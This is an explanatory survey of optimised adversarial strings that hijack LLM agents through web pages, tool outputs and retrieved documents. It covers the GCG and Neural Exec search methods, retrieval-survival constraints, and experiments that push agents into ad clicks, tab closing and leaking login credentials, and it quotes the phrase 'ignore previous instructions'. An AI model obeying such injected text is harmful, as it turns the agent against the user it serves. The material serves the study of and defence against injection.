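# Optimised adversarial strings inside web pages, tool outputs and code files

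## Optimised strings and what changes when they sit inside other content

A large language model reads its input as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and produces its output one token at a time. An optimised adversarial string is a short run of tokens, found by automated search, that makes a model more likely to produce an output an attacker chose. These strings often look like a meaningless jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code. Many language models now run as agents in programs that let them browse the web, read mail, edit files or make payments, so a string that changes an agent's output can also change what the agent does.

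Research on optimised strings inside other content combines two lines of work, each started by a 2023 paper. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in outside content that an application will retrieve while doing a user's task. Its injections were ordinary sentences. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses a model's gradients to build a string token by token. The researchers tested it on chatbots, with the string at the end of the user's message.

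An attacker who targets an agent can usually write only to a carrier (a web page, tool result, document or code file), while other people supply the rest of the model's input.

### The agent's prompt as one sequence

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread mail. The harness begins the prompt with a system prompt, which describes the agent's role and each tool. It then adds the user's request. The model answers with a call to the mail tool. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt, usually in a structured text format such as JSON, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

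Before each query, a chat template, a formatting rule specific to the model, joins the system prompt, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the tool results into a single text, using special tokens to mark where each begins and ends. Hofer (2025) works through a similar case in the master's thesis *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* and explains the consequence for security. Only those tokens separate the developer's instructions from a stranger's email. The same attention mechanism, the computation by which each token's representation draws on other tokens, runs over the whole text, so a sentence in the email can influence the model's next action by the same route as a sentence in the system prompt.

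Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over tool output. This works only to the extent that the model tracks which source each piece of text came from, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source more by style than by role marker. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. When the researchers then put text written in a user's style inside a tool result, the classifiers mostly labelled it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Those attacks used readable text that imitated a role. A GCG string usually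 doesn't imitate anything, so it may work differently, but the weakness of the markers also leaves models open to it.

### Jailbreaks and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. He writes the whole message, wants content the model was trained to refuse, sees the reply at once and can try again. In an indirect injection, the attacker instead controls a passage in the material the agent retrieves, and he wants the agent to take an action that serves him at the user's expense. That action can look ordinary. A mail agent routinely sends emails, and only the context makes a particular email an attack, so training a model to refuse harmful requests only partly addresses this problem.

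Greshake and colleagues listed several ways an attacker can get text into the prompt. The attacker can put it on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, place it in code that other programmers import, or email it directly to an assistant that processes the inbox. Hofer adds that the attacker normally writes the injection in advance and may have only one chance, without seeing how earlier attempts failed.

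Greshake and colleagues also observed that attacks on machine learning had typically needed powerful optimisation, whereas a prompt injection can be a plain request that takes little skill to write. The attacker's instruction in ordinary words is the payload. An optimised string can replace the payload or sit beside it, and some attacks put optimised tokens on both sides of it. The payload alone is therefore the natural baseline for measuring risk, because one can tell little about the string's effect from the combined success rate without knowing how often the payload succeeds by itself.

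### One step of the GCG search

GCG needs a single number to reduce. The attacker fixes a target, the words he wants the model to produce, and measures how unlikely they are given the current input. Writing the input as x and the target tokens as y₁ to y_m, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to produce the target. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.37, and a loss of 7 to about 0.001.

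For chatbots, Zou and colleagues optimised strings to make the model begin with an affirmative phrase that repeats the user's request, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They did not target one complete harmful answer, since many different answers would serve the attacker. They also warned against targeting only the first word of agreement, because a string could make that word more likely by changing the subject.

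The search starts from a placeholder string, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of that string. That is too many to try at every step, so GCG uses gradients to choose a shortlist. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with 1 for the token in place and 0 everywhere else. The model converts this vector into its internal representation with a differentiable operation, so GCG can calculate how the loss would change if any of those zeros rose slightly, even though real text can hold only whole tokens. One backward pass through the model computes this for every position and vocabulary item.

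The most negative slopes mark the most promising replacements. The slopes are only a linear estimate, and swapping one token for another is a large jump, so the estimate can be wrong. GCG therefore uses them only to choose which replacements to test. In the configuration that Zou and colleagues used, it kept the 256 most promising replacements at each position, 5,120 in all for a string of 20 tokens, and drew 512 candidates at random from them, each differing from the current string in one place. It then ran the model on all 512 and computed their exact losses. The candidate with the lowest loss became the new string, and the process repeated for 500 steps in total. The published algorithm does not require the new string to have a lower loss than the one it replaces, so the loss can rise between steps.

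AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. This small difference had a large effect. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful target in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% for GCG and 3% for AutoPrompt.

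The contribution of the gradients is less certain. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked tool-using agents with a version that proposed tokens at random but was otherwise unchanged, and it did about as well as the original. In that setting, the attack's success may come mostly from the exact testing of many candidates.

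GCG is a white-box attack, meaning it requires the model's weights and gradients. An attacker has both for any model whose developer publishes the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, as with a hosted commercial model. They can use a search method that works with this limited access, such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another. They can also optimise a string on an open model and try it on the closed one.

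Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open models of the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tested them on other models. Counting a request as broken if any one of several strings worked, they reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These were chat models of 2023, and the figures do not carry over to current agents. A more lasting finding from the same experiments is that, after a certain number of steps, the loss on the source models kept falling while success on the other models declined, because the string had begun to overfit to the source models. A string can also overfit to the text around it.

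### Text before and after the string

In the original chatbot experiments nothing followed the string except the marker that opens the model's turn. Inside a carrier there is text on both sides. Before it come the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and the opening part of the page or file. After it come the rest of the carrier and whatever the harness adds. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML*, wrote the objective for this case. With a for the text before, s for the string, b for the text after and y for the target, the search looks for

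$$\min_{s}\; -\log p(y \mid a, s, b).$$

The algorithm runs as before, changing only the tokens of s and holding a and b fixed. But the string now has to affect the model's output even after the model has read b. In the web agent that Johnson and colleagues attacked, the prompt contains a simplified text version of the page and a description of the actions the agent may take. The string can affect how the model processes the tokens after it, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones, but not the tokens before it.

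Studies of chat jailbreaks confirm that the string's position alone can change how often an attack succeeds. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models with 100 harmful requests, once with the string at the end of the request and once with it at the beginning. On Mistral-7B the suffix succeeded 94% of the time and the prefix 71%. On Qwen2.5-7B the prefix did better, at 60% against 45% for the suffix. On the other three models the suffix did slightly better. *SlotGCG* (2026) found that the end of the prompt was not the best place for the string in any of 50 prompts.

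Eddoubi and colleagues also moved finished strings to the opposite end of the attacker's message. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 and tried on Vicuna succeeded in 24% of cases at the end of the message, and in 73% when success at either the start or the end counted. Some of this gain is expected, because a second attempt can only raise the total, but many of the suffixes worked only at the start, where they had not been optimised. In all these tests, the string stayed inside the attacker's own short message. In an agent, thousands of tokens can surround a 30-token string, and we cannot tell from chat results how strongly position matters at that scale.

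### A competing task and a required action

In a jailbreak, the request and the optimised string both make the same output more likely, and the main obstacle is the model's training to refuse. In an injection, the prompt already contains a legitimate request for something else, so another action is highly probable before the string has any effect.

Johnson and colleagues found this pattern when they examined failures of strings that otherwise worked across many tasks. Some failures came when the user's instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. In others, the model began with a sentence of reasoning, as the prompt template encouraged, and did not produce the target. The researchers saw no relation between these latter failures and the preceding instructions. They attributed both kinds of failure to a high prior probability for some competing token. Their account is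 qualitative, but it fits the objective and suggests that the choice of user tasks can affect test results. Open-ended requests may well give a higher attack success rate (ASR) than precise ones, where ASR is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An attack on an agent also has to meet a stricter standard than one on a chatbot, which can comply in any wording. The agent's output has to be something the harness can parse as an action, with the right function and arguments. Johnson and colleagues used a short action call as the target, such as a click on a numbered page element, and counted a success only when the response passed the harness's syntax check and triggered the intended function. For some sites, this method counted more successes than exact matching did, because the model had written double quotation marks where the target had single ones and the harness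 accepted either.

Longer actions are harder to elicit. Hofer considered using the full JSON tool call as the target but described several problems. Brackets, quotes and field names add many tokens, and the string has to make each of them likely. Models often begin with a sentence of acknowledgement before a call, so the string would have to suppress that sentence as well as trigger the right call. When an attack takes several calls, a later one may need information that an earlier one returns, such as a file's identifier, which the attacker cannot write into the target beforehand.

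Hofer therefore used as the target a sentence in which the agent says, in its usual manner, that it will now do what the attacker asks. His paper with Debenedetti and Tramèr compared the two targets on a reduced set of tasks and confirmed that the sentence worked better. However, a model can announce an action and then fail to carry it out, or make the call with a wrong argument. Hofer and colleagues therefore judged success by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for instance to see whether the agent had sent the email. Checking only for the target sentence would measure how well the search had done, which can differ from how often the agent misbehaves.

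### Surroundings the attacker cannot see

The objective above assumes that the attacker knows a and b, but usually he knows neither in full. He writes the string before the agent runs, without seeing the user's request, the agent's earlier steps or the other material that will share the prompt. Hofer and colleagues treat this knowledge separately from access to the model, since an attacker may have all the weights of an open model and still not know what its user will ask. In their single-task setting, the attacker knows the exact task and the state of the environment. In their task-universal setting, he knows only what sort of tasks to expect. In both settings, they assume he knows the agent's design, including its prompt template and tool formats, because a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

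For the single-task setting, Hofer first ran the agent and recorded the conversation up to the point where the tool result with the injection arrives, then ran the search on that recording. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the resulting success rate assumes an attacker who can predict that conversation almost perfectly.

Hofer argues that lacking this foresight handicaps an attacker less than one might expect. The string only has to turn the model towards the attacker's goal, because the prompt already describes the tools and the format for calling them, and the model can use those descriptions to assemble a correct call. If Hofer is right, one string could work under many different prompts, provided the attacker searched for one that does.

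The universal objective does so by scoring one string in n contexts at once:

$$\min_{s}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid a_i, s, b_i).$$

In the original chatbot version, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests. At each step they scaled the gradients from the different requests to the same length, combined them, and chose the candidate with the lowest total loss. They began with one request and added the next only when the string succeeded on all the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with all 25. On 100 requests not used in the optimisation, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Only the request before the string varied in that experiment, whereas Johnson and colleagues also varied the text after it. They built complete agent prompts and cut each one at the place in the page where an attacker could write.

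An example with invented numbers shows why the sum matters. A hotel's web page carries a string, and three users' agents read the page. In context 1 the user wants a summary of the reviews, in context 2 the price of a double room, and in context 3 the check-in time. The search for string A used only context 1, while the search for string B used all three. Each cell gives the loss, with the probability of the target in brackets.

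| String | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 (0.82) | 6.0 (0.002) | 7.0 (0.001) | 4.4 |
| B | 1.0 (0.37) | 1.2 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.33) | 1.1 |

B produces the target about a third of the time in all three contexts, while A does so more than twice as often as B in context 1 but almost never in the other two. An attacker who cannot choose the victim's task would therefore want B, but an evaluator who tests each string only where it was optimised would wrongly report A as the greater threat.

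Measured success also depends on how the harness picks tokens. The probabilities in the table apply when the model samples from its distribution. If the harness instead always takes the most likely token, and the target has five tokens, a loss of 1.0 can mean a probability of about 0.82 for each token, and the agent then produces the target every time. String B's measured success could therefore rise from a third of runs to all of them with no change to the string or the page. String A gains little in contexts 2 and 3, where a loss of 6.0 or 7.0 over five tokens means that the model very probably departs from the target at some point.

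The contexts can also be combined in different ways. Hofer and colleagues state their universal objective as a sum of probabilities, but their program minimises the average loss, and these can rank strings differently. An invented string C with losses of 0.05, 0.1 and 7.0 has probabilities of about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.001. These add up to 1.86, against 1.00 for B, so C ranks higher on the sum because it nearly always works in two contexts, even though it fails in the third. But its mean loss is about 2.4, against 1.1 for B, because the logarithm turns one near-zero probability into a very large loss. A search that minimises average loss will therefore tend to improve results in the hardest contexts, sometimes lowering the attack success rate that the experimenters report.

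### From tokens to text and back

The search treats the string as a list of tokens, but a carrier stores characters. The attacker has to decode the tokens into text, and when the agent retrieves the carrier, a tokeniser splits that text into tokens again, perhaps at different points. If a search settled on the two tokens "note" and "book" side by side, the written text would be "notebook", which the tokeniser might well return as one token. The model would then receive an input whose loss the search had not computed. The first or last characters of the string can also merge with neighbouring characters in the carrier, with the same result.

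Hofer dealt with this by having the program decode each candidate to text, encode the text again and compare the result with the original tokens. If they differ, the program sets the candidate's loss to infinity so the search skips it. If every candidate in a step fails, the program logs a warning and takes the best one anyway so the search can continue. The universal version checks each candidate string in many contexts and, by default, rejects it if it fails in more than half of them.

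Software between the carrier and the model can also alter the string's characters. Tool results often pass through JSON or YAML, which can replace certain characters with escape codes. Hofer and colleagues limited their search to printable ASCII (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) so that the strings would survive this processing. The limit removes most of the risk but probably not all of it, because JSON escapes quotation marks and backslashes, which are both printable ASCII.

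The check mattered less than Hofer had expected. He concluded that small shifts in token boundaries had little effect on attack success and that the overall context mattered more. The check is still useful for measurement, because without it researchers can't tell from the success rate alone whether an attack failed because the model resisted the string or because the string never reached the model intact.

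## Retrieved documents: the Neural Exec triggers

Zou and colleagues used the universal objective to build jailbreak strings. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) was an early attempt to build strings for injection. Hand-written injections usually combine a payload with text meant to pull the model off its current task, such as a sentence asking it to ignore previous instructions. Pasquini and colleagues called this text the execution trigger and used automated search to find tokens that would do this better.

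Their targets were applications that summarise, translate or answer questions about outside documents. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software selects the passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives the model only those. An attacker's text can affect the model only if it is among the selected passages.

### A payload the attacker can exchange

A Neural Exec trigger consists of a prefix and a suffix placed around a payload written in ordinary words. The main experiments used 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, because hand-written triggers tend to put most of their text first. The search changes only these 20 tokens, and the attacker can insert a different payload without searching again.

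This requires a target that changes with the payload. Pasquini and colleagues used the answer the model gives when it receives the payload alone, as if a user had asked for it. Write c for the payload, G(c) for that answer, s₁ and s₂ for the prefix and suffix, and a and b, as before, for the text on either side. The search then looks for

$$\min_{s_1,\,s_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b,c}\left[-\log p(G(c) \mid a, s_1, c, s_2, b)\right],$$

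where the average runs over many surroundings and many payloads. A perfect trigger would make the model answer c as though a and b were not there. The name comes from exec, an operating-system call that replaces the running program with another.

This objective does not reward overcoming a refusal. If the model refuses the payload when a user asks for it directly, G(c) is that refusal, and a perfect trigger would reproduce it. The trigger makes the model treat the attacker's text as a user's request, which is enough for any injection whose payload looks harmless on its own.

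Because the model could carry out the payload in many other wordings, Pasquini and colleagues gave more weight to the early tokens of G(c), which largely determine whether the model starts on the payload or on the user's task. In an answer of m tokens, they multiplied the loss on token j by (m − j)². In a 100-token answer, the first token has a weight of 9,801, the fiftieth 2,500 and the last 0. They found that this weighting produced more effective triggers.

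### Searching over prompts, payloads and positions

The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the user's task or how the application assembles its prompt. To simulate these unknowns, the researchers wrote a generator that combines tasks, system prompts and documents from separate pools in about a million possible ways. The tasks include summarising or translating a text, comparing several texts, answering a question from retrieved passages and documenting code. Most of the documents are paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. The payloads come from roughly 50,000 instructions used to train the Alpaca model. The researchers left out any that a model could answer in fewer than 150 characters.

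At each step the program draws a batch of prompts and payloads, wraps each payload in the current trigger and inserts the result at a random position in a document. The rest follows GCG with small changes, such as replacing several tokens at a time early in the search and only one later. The search stops when the average loss on 100 separate examples no longer falls, usually after 150 to 250 steps.

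The words immediately before the prefix and after the suffix change with each example, so the search should favour tokens that still work inside an unfamiliar paragraph.

### Constraints for the retrieval pipeline

A typical RAG application splits documents into chunks of limited length. An embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, converts each chunk and the user's question into vectors. The application then copies the k chunks closest to the question into the prompt. Some applications also clean the text. Pasquini and colleagues added constraints to protect the injection at each stage.

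- **Splitting.** Most chunkers prefer to cut at line breaks, and hand-written triggers often contain line breaks to set themselves apart from the preceding text. The Neural Exec search excludes the newline token, so the whole injection fits on one line inside a paragraph.
- **Cleaning.** The search uses only printable ASCII characters. It also avoids the exact tags that mark instructions in the model's chat template, because the researchers expected applications to filter those out.
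- **Ranking.** The attacker surrounds the injection with ordinary text on the topic he expects users to ask about, which the researchers call guide-text. The injected tokens can still pull the chunk's vector away from that topic. The program therefore adds a term to each candidate's loss, the average distance between the vectors of the guide-text with and without the injection. Computing it takes only the embedding model's outputs.

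Chunk size limits how much guide-text fits alongside the injection. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20 optimised tokens take up 100 characters and the payload another 80. A 500-character chunk has room for 320 characters of guide-text and can still look relevant to the question. A 200-character chunk has room for only 20, and most possible chunk boundaries would split the injection.

### Success once the text is in the prompt

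In the main test, Pasquini and colleagues placed the injection directly in the prompt, without retrieval. They built one trigger for each of four open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5), starting from random tokens. They tested each one on 100 new combinations of prompt and payload from the same generator, alongside 12 hand-written triggers, which could use line breaks.

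The optimised triggers succeeded in 91% of cases on average. On every model, they succeeded at least twice as often as the best hand-written trigger. The paper reports a 500% improvement on OpenChat3.5, which, judging by its other figures, probably means five times the success rate. The comparison shows how much optimisation improves on hand-written triggers, but it doesn't include a baseline with the payload alone.

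The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, one of the four models under attack, to judge whether each output carried out the payload. They had checked its accuracy by hand on 20 examples. They counted a partial execution, where the model carried out both the payload and the user's task, as a success.

A separate group obtained a similar figure. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for tracing a model's output to the parts of its input that influenced it. Its tests included the published Llama-3-8B trigger on the original test set, where the attack worked in 91 of 100 cases. In 90 of those, the method ranked the injection as the most influential part of the input. This result is encouraging for detecting injections after the fact, at least where the injection takes over the whole answer.

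Pasquini and colleagues also started the search from a hand-written trigger instead of random tokens. The resulting triggers kept some of its readable wording and did slightly worse on the model they were built for, but they transferred better to other models. The trigger built from random tokens for OpenChat3.5 did worse than the best hand-written trigger on two of the other three models. The version that started from hand-written text beat the hand-written triggers on those models by 170%. Triggers transferred more easily between closely related models. A trigger built for Mistral-7B did better than the best hand-written one on five models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, though its success varied.

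Many of the triggers contain fragments of code, especially brackets and comment markers that would close one block of text or open another. All the triggers for the two Mistral models contain near-copies of the tag that opens an instruction, although the search could not use the tag itself. These near-copies fit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later described, and suggest that at least some strings found by gradient search imitate a role.

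Filtering only the exact tags is too narrow a defence. A list of known triggers would not help much either, because two triggers for Mistral-7B from the same set-up, with different random seeds, shared only 5% of their tokens and worked equally well.

### How often the text survives retrieval

Pasquini and colleagues measured retrieval separately in a second experiment. They took a question from SQuAD 2.0, placed the injection in the paragraph paired with it, and mixed in other paragraphs from the dataset. They ran a common open-source RAG pipeline 500 times for each trigger and setting, and counted an attack as successful if one of the retrieved chunks contained the complete injection.

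With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, the optimised triggers survived about 80% of the time on average. The hand-written triggers survived less often, mainly because the chunker split them at their line breaks. Triggers optimised without the embedding-distance term also survived less often than those optimised with it. That difference was large when the chunks were small or the pipeline retrieved few of them, and it shrank as the pipeline retrieved more.

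The experiment stopped before the model produced an answer. If survival and execution were independent, the 80% and 91% rates would give a combined rate of about 73%, but the paper did not measure it.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The guide-text was the paragraph that answered the user's question, and the pipeline ranked chunks with the same embedding model that the search had used. The injected text also had little competition, because the procedure added only as many other paragraphs as the pipeline retrieved chunks (five when k = 5), and the researchers drew them without regard to the question.

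Competition from relevant documents strongly affects whether a malicious text is retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 document collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million texts. They added one malicious text per question and checked whether it reached the top five results. A plainly worded injection with nothing added to help it get retrieved never did. Copying the user's question in front of it helped, but on the hardest collection only about 20% reached the top five. In the MS MARCO collection, their own attack failed mostly on questions that already had closely matching documents.

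Neural Exec uses ordinary guide-text for retrieval and optimised tokens to take over the model, whereas Chang and colleagues' attack uses an optimised short prefix for retrieval and a plain instruction for the takeover. Prefixes of five to ten tokens gave near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections, provided the attacker knew the question and could query the embedding model the retrieval system used. A prefix optimised on a small Qwen embedding model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Guide-text on the right topic probably depends less on the particular embedding model, but Pasquini and colleagues tested only one.

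*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-media and other web content, found that models followed injected instructions less often when the application cleaned up HTML and Markdown, normalised Unicode characters and used a stricter prompt. The paper did not test cleaning separately. Normalisation leaves ASCII text unchanged, so it would not affect a Neural Exec trigger. An HTML cleaner might, since some of the published triggers contain pieces of HTML comment syntax.

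Pasquini and colleagues ran the complete chain once on a live service, HuggingChat, with a harmless payload on one author's personal page. When a user asked about that author by name, the service retrieved the page and the model followed the payload. The same trigger worked on the other chat models the service offered. The test confirms that the stages can work together in a real application, but a question that names the page's owner makes retrieval unusually easy.

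### From one prompt to an agent

The experiments varied much of what an attacker can't control within a single prompt: the user's task, the system prompt, the document, the injection's position in it and the number of other documents. They also varied the payload. The high success rate on new combinations is good evidence that a trigger needn't depend on a particular context, although the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts.

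Each test was one query and one answer, so other conditions stayed fixed. The prompts had no tool descriptions or record of earlier steps. The document was in the same message as the user's task, whereas an agent usually receives it as a lower-priority tool result. An attack succeeded if the model produced text that satisfied the payload, and the model did not have to produce a valid tool call.

Most, but not all, of these differences should make an agent harder to attack. An agent's harness keeps the retrieved text in the prompt for later queries, so the trigger has several chances to work. Partial execution may also suit an attacker better than a complete takeover, because a user who receives the summary he asked for has less reason to check what else the agent did.

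Later work has used the triggers mostly in single-prompt tests. *SecAlign* (2024) proposes a defence against injection and tests it on Neural Exec and other attacks. RSAC's 2026 blog post *Rotten Apples*, to which Pasquini contributed, reported a 76% success rate over 100 prompts on the language model built into Apple's devices. The injections were inside Wikipedia paragraphs, and the attack had to get past Apple's input and output filters. Apple has since strengthened its protections.

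Hofer and colleagues used the same structure in tool results. They put 15 optimised tokens before the fixed payload and 15 after it, because they found that tokens on both sides worked better than the same number on one side. This arrangement is not standard, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) attacks the same kind of tool-using agent but optimises only a suffix after a fixed instruction.

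## Web pages: triggers tested on real sites

In the Neural Exec tests, an attack succeeded when the model wrote the wrong text. A web agent acts in a browser, so a string on a page can make it click a link, fill in a form or close a tab. Johnson and colleagues used GCG to build such strings for pages from real sites. Their agent ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. They later published the work as a system demonstration, *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which covers one agent program and one model, with no defences.

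### From HTML to the prompt

A browser parses a page's HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The DOM is often too long for a model's prompt, and it includes layout containers and other material that an agent rarely needs. Browsers also build an accessibility tree, which screen readers use to describe pages to blind people. *WebArena* (2023), which introduced a set of test websites for agents, describes this tree as the part of the DOM that is relevant and useful for displaying the page's contents. The accessibility tree is shorter than the DOM but keeps most of the page's structure.

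Johnson and colleagues used BrowserGym, an open-source framework for web agents. According to *WorkArena* (2024), BrowserGym gets the tree from Chrome and gives every element an identifier. Software then turns the tree into text. According to *Region4Web* (2026), this software drops elements with no accessible content and writes the identifier, role, name and value of each remaining element, indented to show its place in the tree. A link at the bottom of a page might become `[142] link 'Read our blog'`.

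The finished prompt contains general instructions, the user's goal, the tree and a description of the available actions. If the model answers `click('142')`, BrowserGym makes the browser click the link and extracts the tree of the resulting page for the next query. The model reads a visitor's comment in the same tree as the site's own buttons.

The text around a string depends on the agent as well as the page. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a framework that supplies a nearly raw tree and leaves the filtering and formatting to each agent. *Region4Web*, for example, keeps some grouping elements that BrowserGym's usual method removes, and adds addresses for links and images that have no name. A string optimised for one agent's version of a page may therefore be surrounded by different text in another's.

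### One site and one task

In the setting that requires the most knowledge, the attacker knows the page and the user's exact request. Johnson and colleagues chose five sites and one target action for each.

| Site | Target action | Imagined purpose |
|---|---|---|
| chess.com | Report that the task is infeasible, with a message about cheating | Stop agents from playing for users |
| A binary-number game | Click a link to a blog | Bring the blog more visitors |
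| City Brew Tours | Click a banner advertisement | Send agents to an advertiser, possibly to malware |
| Norway's mission to the UN | Click the link to its Twitter page | Gain followers |
| Google Translate | Close the tab | Turn away automated traffic |

Several of these actions would benefit the site's owner, who can write anywhere on the page. An outsider would have to put the trigger in a comment, profile, forum post or advertisement.

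The researchers ran ten searches per site, each with a different user task, and consistently found strings that worked. They reported the time each search took rather than a success rate. With standard settings, a search took several hours. Testing fewer candidates per step brought the average below three hours, and starting from a string that already contained the target action brought it below one hour. Longer strings did not speed up the search.

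The fastest searches suggest that part of a string's effect may come from the model copying an action it has just read. The paper doesn't test the payload on its own, so we can't tell from its results how much the optimisation added.

### One site and any task

In the second setting, the attacker knows the page but not the user's request. Johnson and colleagues optimised one string per site over 25 user tasks, using the universal objective, and tested each string on 200 tasks for its site. The lowest attack success rate was 83%, on City Brew Tours. With 200 tasks, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

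This is good evidence that an attacker who knows the page does not need to know the task, but the page itself stayed fixed. The paper's description of the prompt puts the user's goal before the tree. If the prompt followed that order, only the text before the string differed between training and testing.

The target actions depended on the page too. Johnson and colleagues imagine an attacker placing a string in an advertisement that appears on many sites. But the target action for City Brew Tours was a click on element 551, the banner's number on that page. On another site, 551 would probably be a different element or not exist. Even on the same site, a new menu item could change the numbering.

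An attack also needed only one action to succeed. One action is enough if the goal is an unwanted click, but the result provides little evidence about goals that take several steps.

The strings failed on some tasks with one obvious action, such as following City Brew Tours on Twitter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a string multiplies the odds of the target action against the correct action by 3,000. For a vague task, those odds might start at 1 to 150. The string raises them to 20 to 1, so the agent takes the target action 95% of the time. For a precise task, the odds might start at 1 to 22,000. The same string raises them to only about 1 to 7, so the agent takes the target action 12% of the time.

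In the other failures, the model began its reply with reasoning, so it chose its action after text that the search had not included in its loss.

### Many login pages

In the third setting, the task stays fixed and the page varies. Johnson and colleagues imagined a malicious browser extension that adds a dialog box to any login page, containing a string that makes the agent send the user's credentials to an outsider. They simulated this with copies of real login pages for forums and social media sites. They optimised one string over eight pages and tested it on eleven others.

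The string obtained both the username and the password on seven of the eight training pages, but on only three of the eleven new ones. It obtained just one of the two on another three new pages, so the attack success rate on new pages is 55% if either credential counts. Eleven pages are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for obtaining both credentials runs from about 6% to 61%.

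The drop suggests that changes to the page weakened the attack more than changes to the task did. The comparison is imperfect because the login attack had a harder goal and the search used eight contexts instead of 25. More training pages might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also did not vary page and task together, but a string in a widely distributed advertisement would have to work across different pages and tasks.

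### Transfer to other models

Johnson and colleagues tried the strings from the second setting on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, without success. They suggest optimising over several models at once, as Zou and colleagues had done for jailbreaks, but did not test this.

The failure fits other evidence that strings overfit to the model they were built on. It may also have happened simply because the models couldn't produce valid actions, including the attacker's. Llama-2-7B accepts only 4,096 tokens, which many pages would exceed, and the paper does not report whether either model could operate the agent properly without an attack.

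Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers defend against these attacks by keeping the model secret and regularly changing the format of the agent's actions. Changing the format would probably defeat a string whose target is a literal call such as `click('551')`. It would be less effective against a target like Hofer's, a sentence announcing what the agent will do, because the model can still find the current format in its prompt. An ordinary instruction doesn't depend on the format either.

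### Starting an attack and finishing it

Johnson and colleagues assumed quite powerful attackers. An extension that can alter every login page can often read what the user types there, even without an agent. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of assumption in earlier work, giving the example of an attacker who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page and can already collect card numbers from human customers.

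WASP is a benchmark of hand-written injections on working copies of a Reddit-like forum and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker is an ordinary user who can post an issue or a message but can't change the page's layout, edit other people's text or access the model's weights. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project, changing the user's email address and giving a stranger access to a repository. WASP combines each goal with two simple user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and two injection templates, which makes 84 cases.

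They measured success in two ways. For partial success, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it. For complete success, a program checked the state of the site, for instance whether the project was gone. These are some of the results without an added warning in the system prompt:

| Model | How it received the page | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal |
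|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accessibility tree in tool results | 54% | 0% |
| o1 | Accessibility tree in tool results | 86% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots | 54% | 4% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first action after reading the injection served the attacker in nearly half the cases. It then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The agent's design contributed, because it showed GPT-4o only the current page and its address. Once the agent followed an instruction to another page, that instruction was no longer in the prompt. One of the templates therefore included the instruction in the link.

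Here too, attacks worked better when the attacker knew the user's task. In tests with a warning in the system prompt, replacing the user's actual task with a generic phrase reduced diversions from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Johnson and colleagues' universal strings dealt with unknown tasks much better, but on a different model and for much simpler goals, so their 83% isn't comparable with either column of the table. Each of WASP's user tasks also has one obvious action, and some of the optimised strings failed on tasks of that kind.

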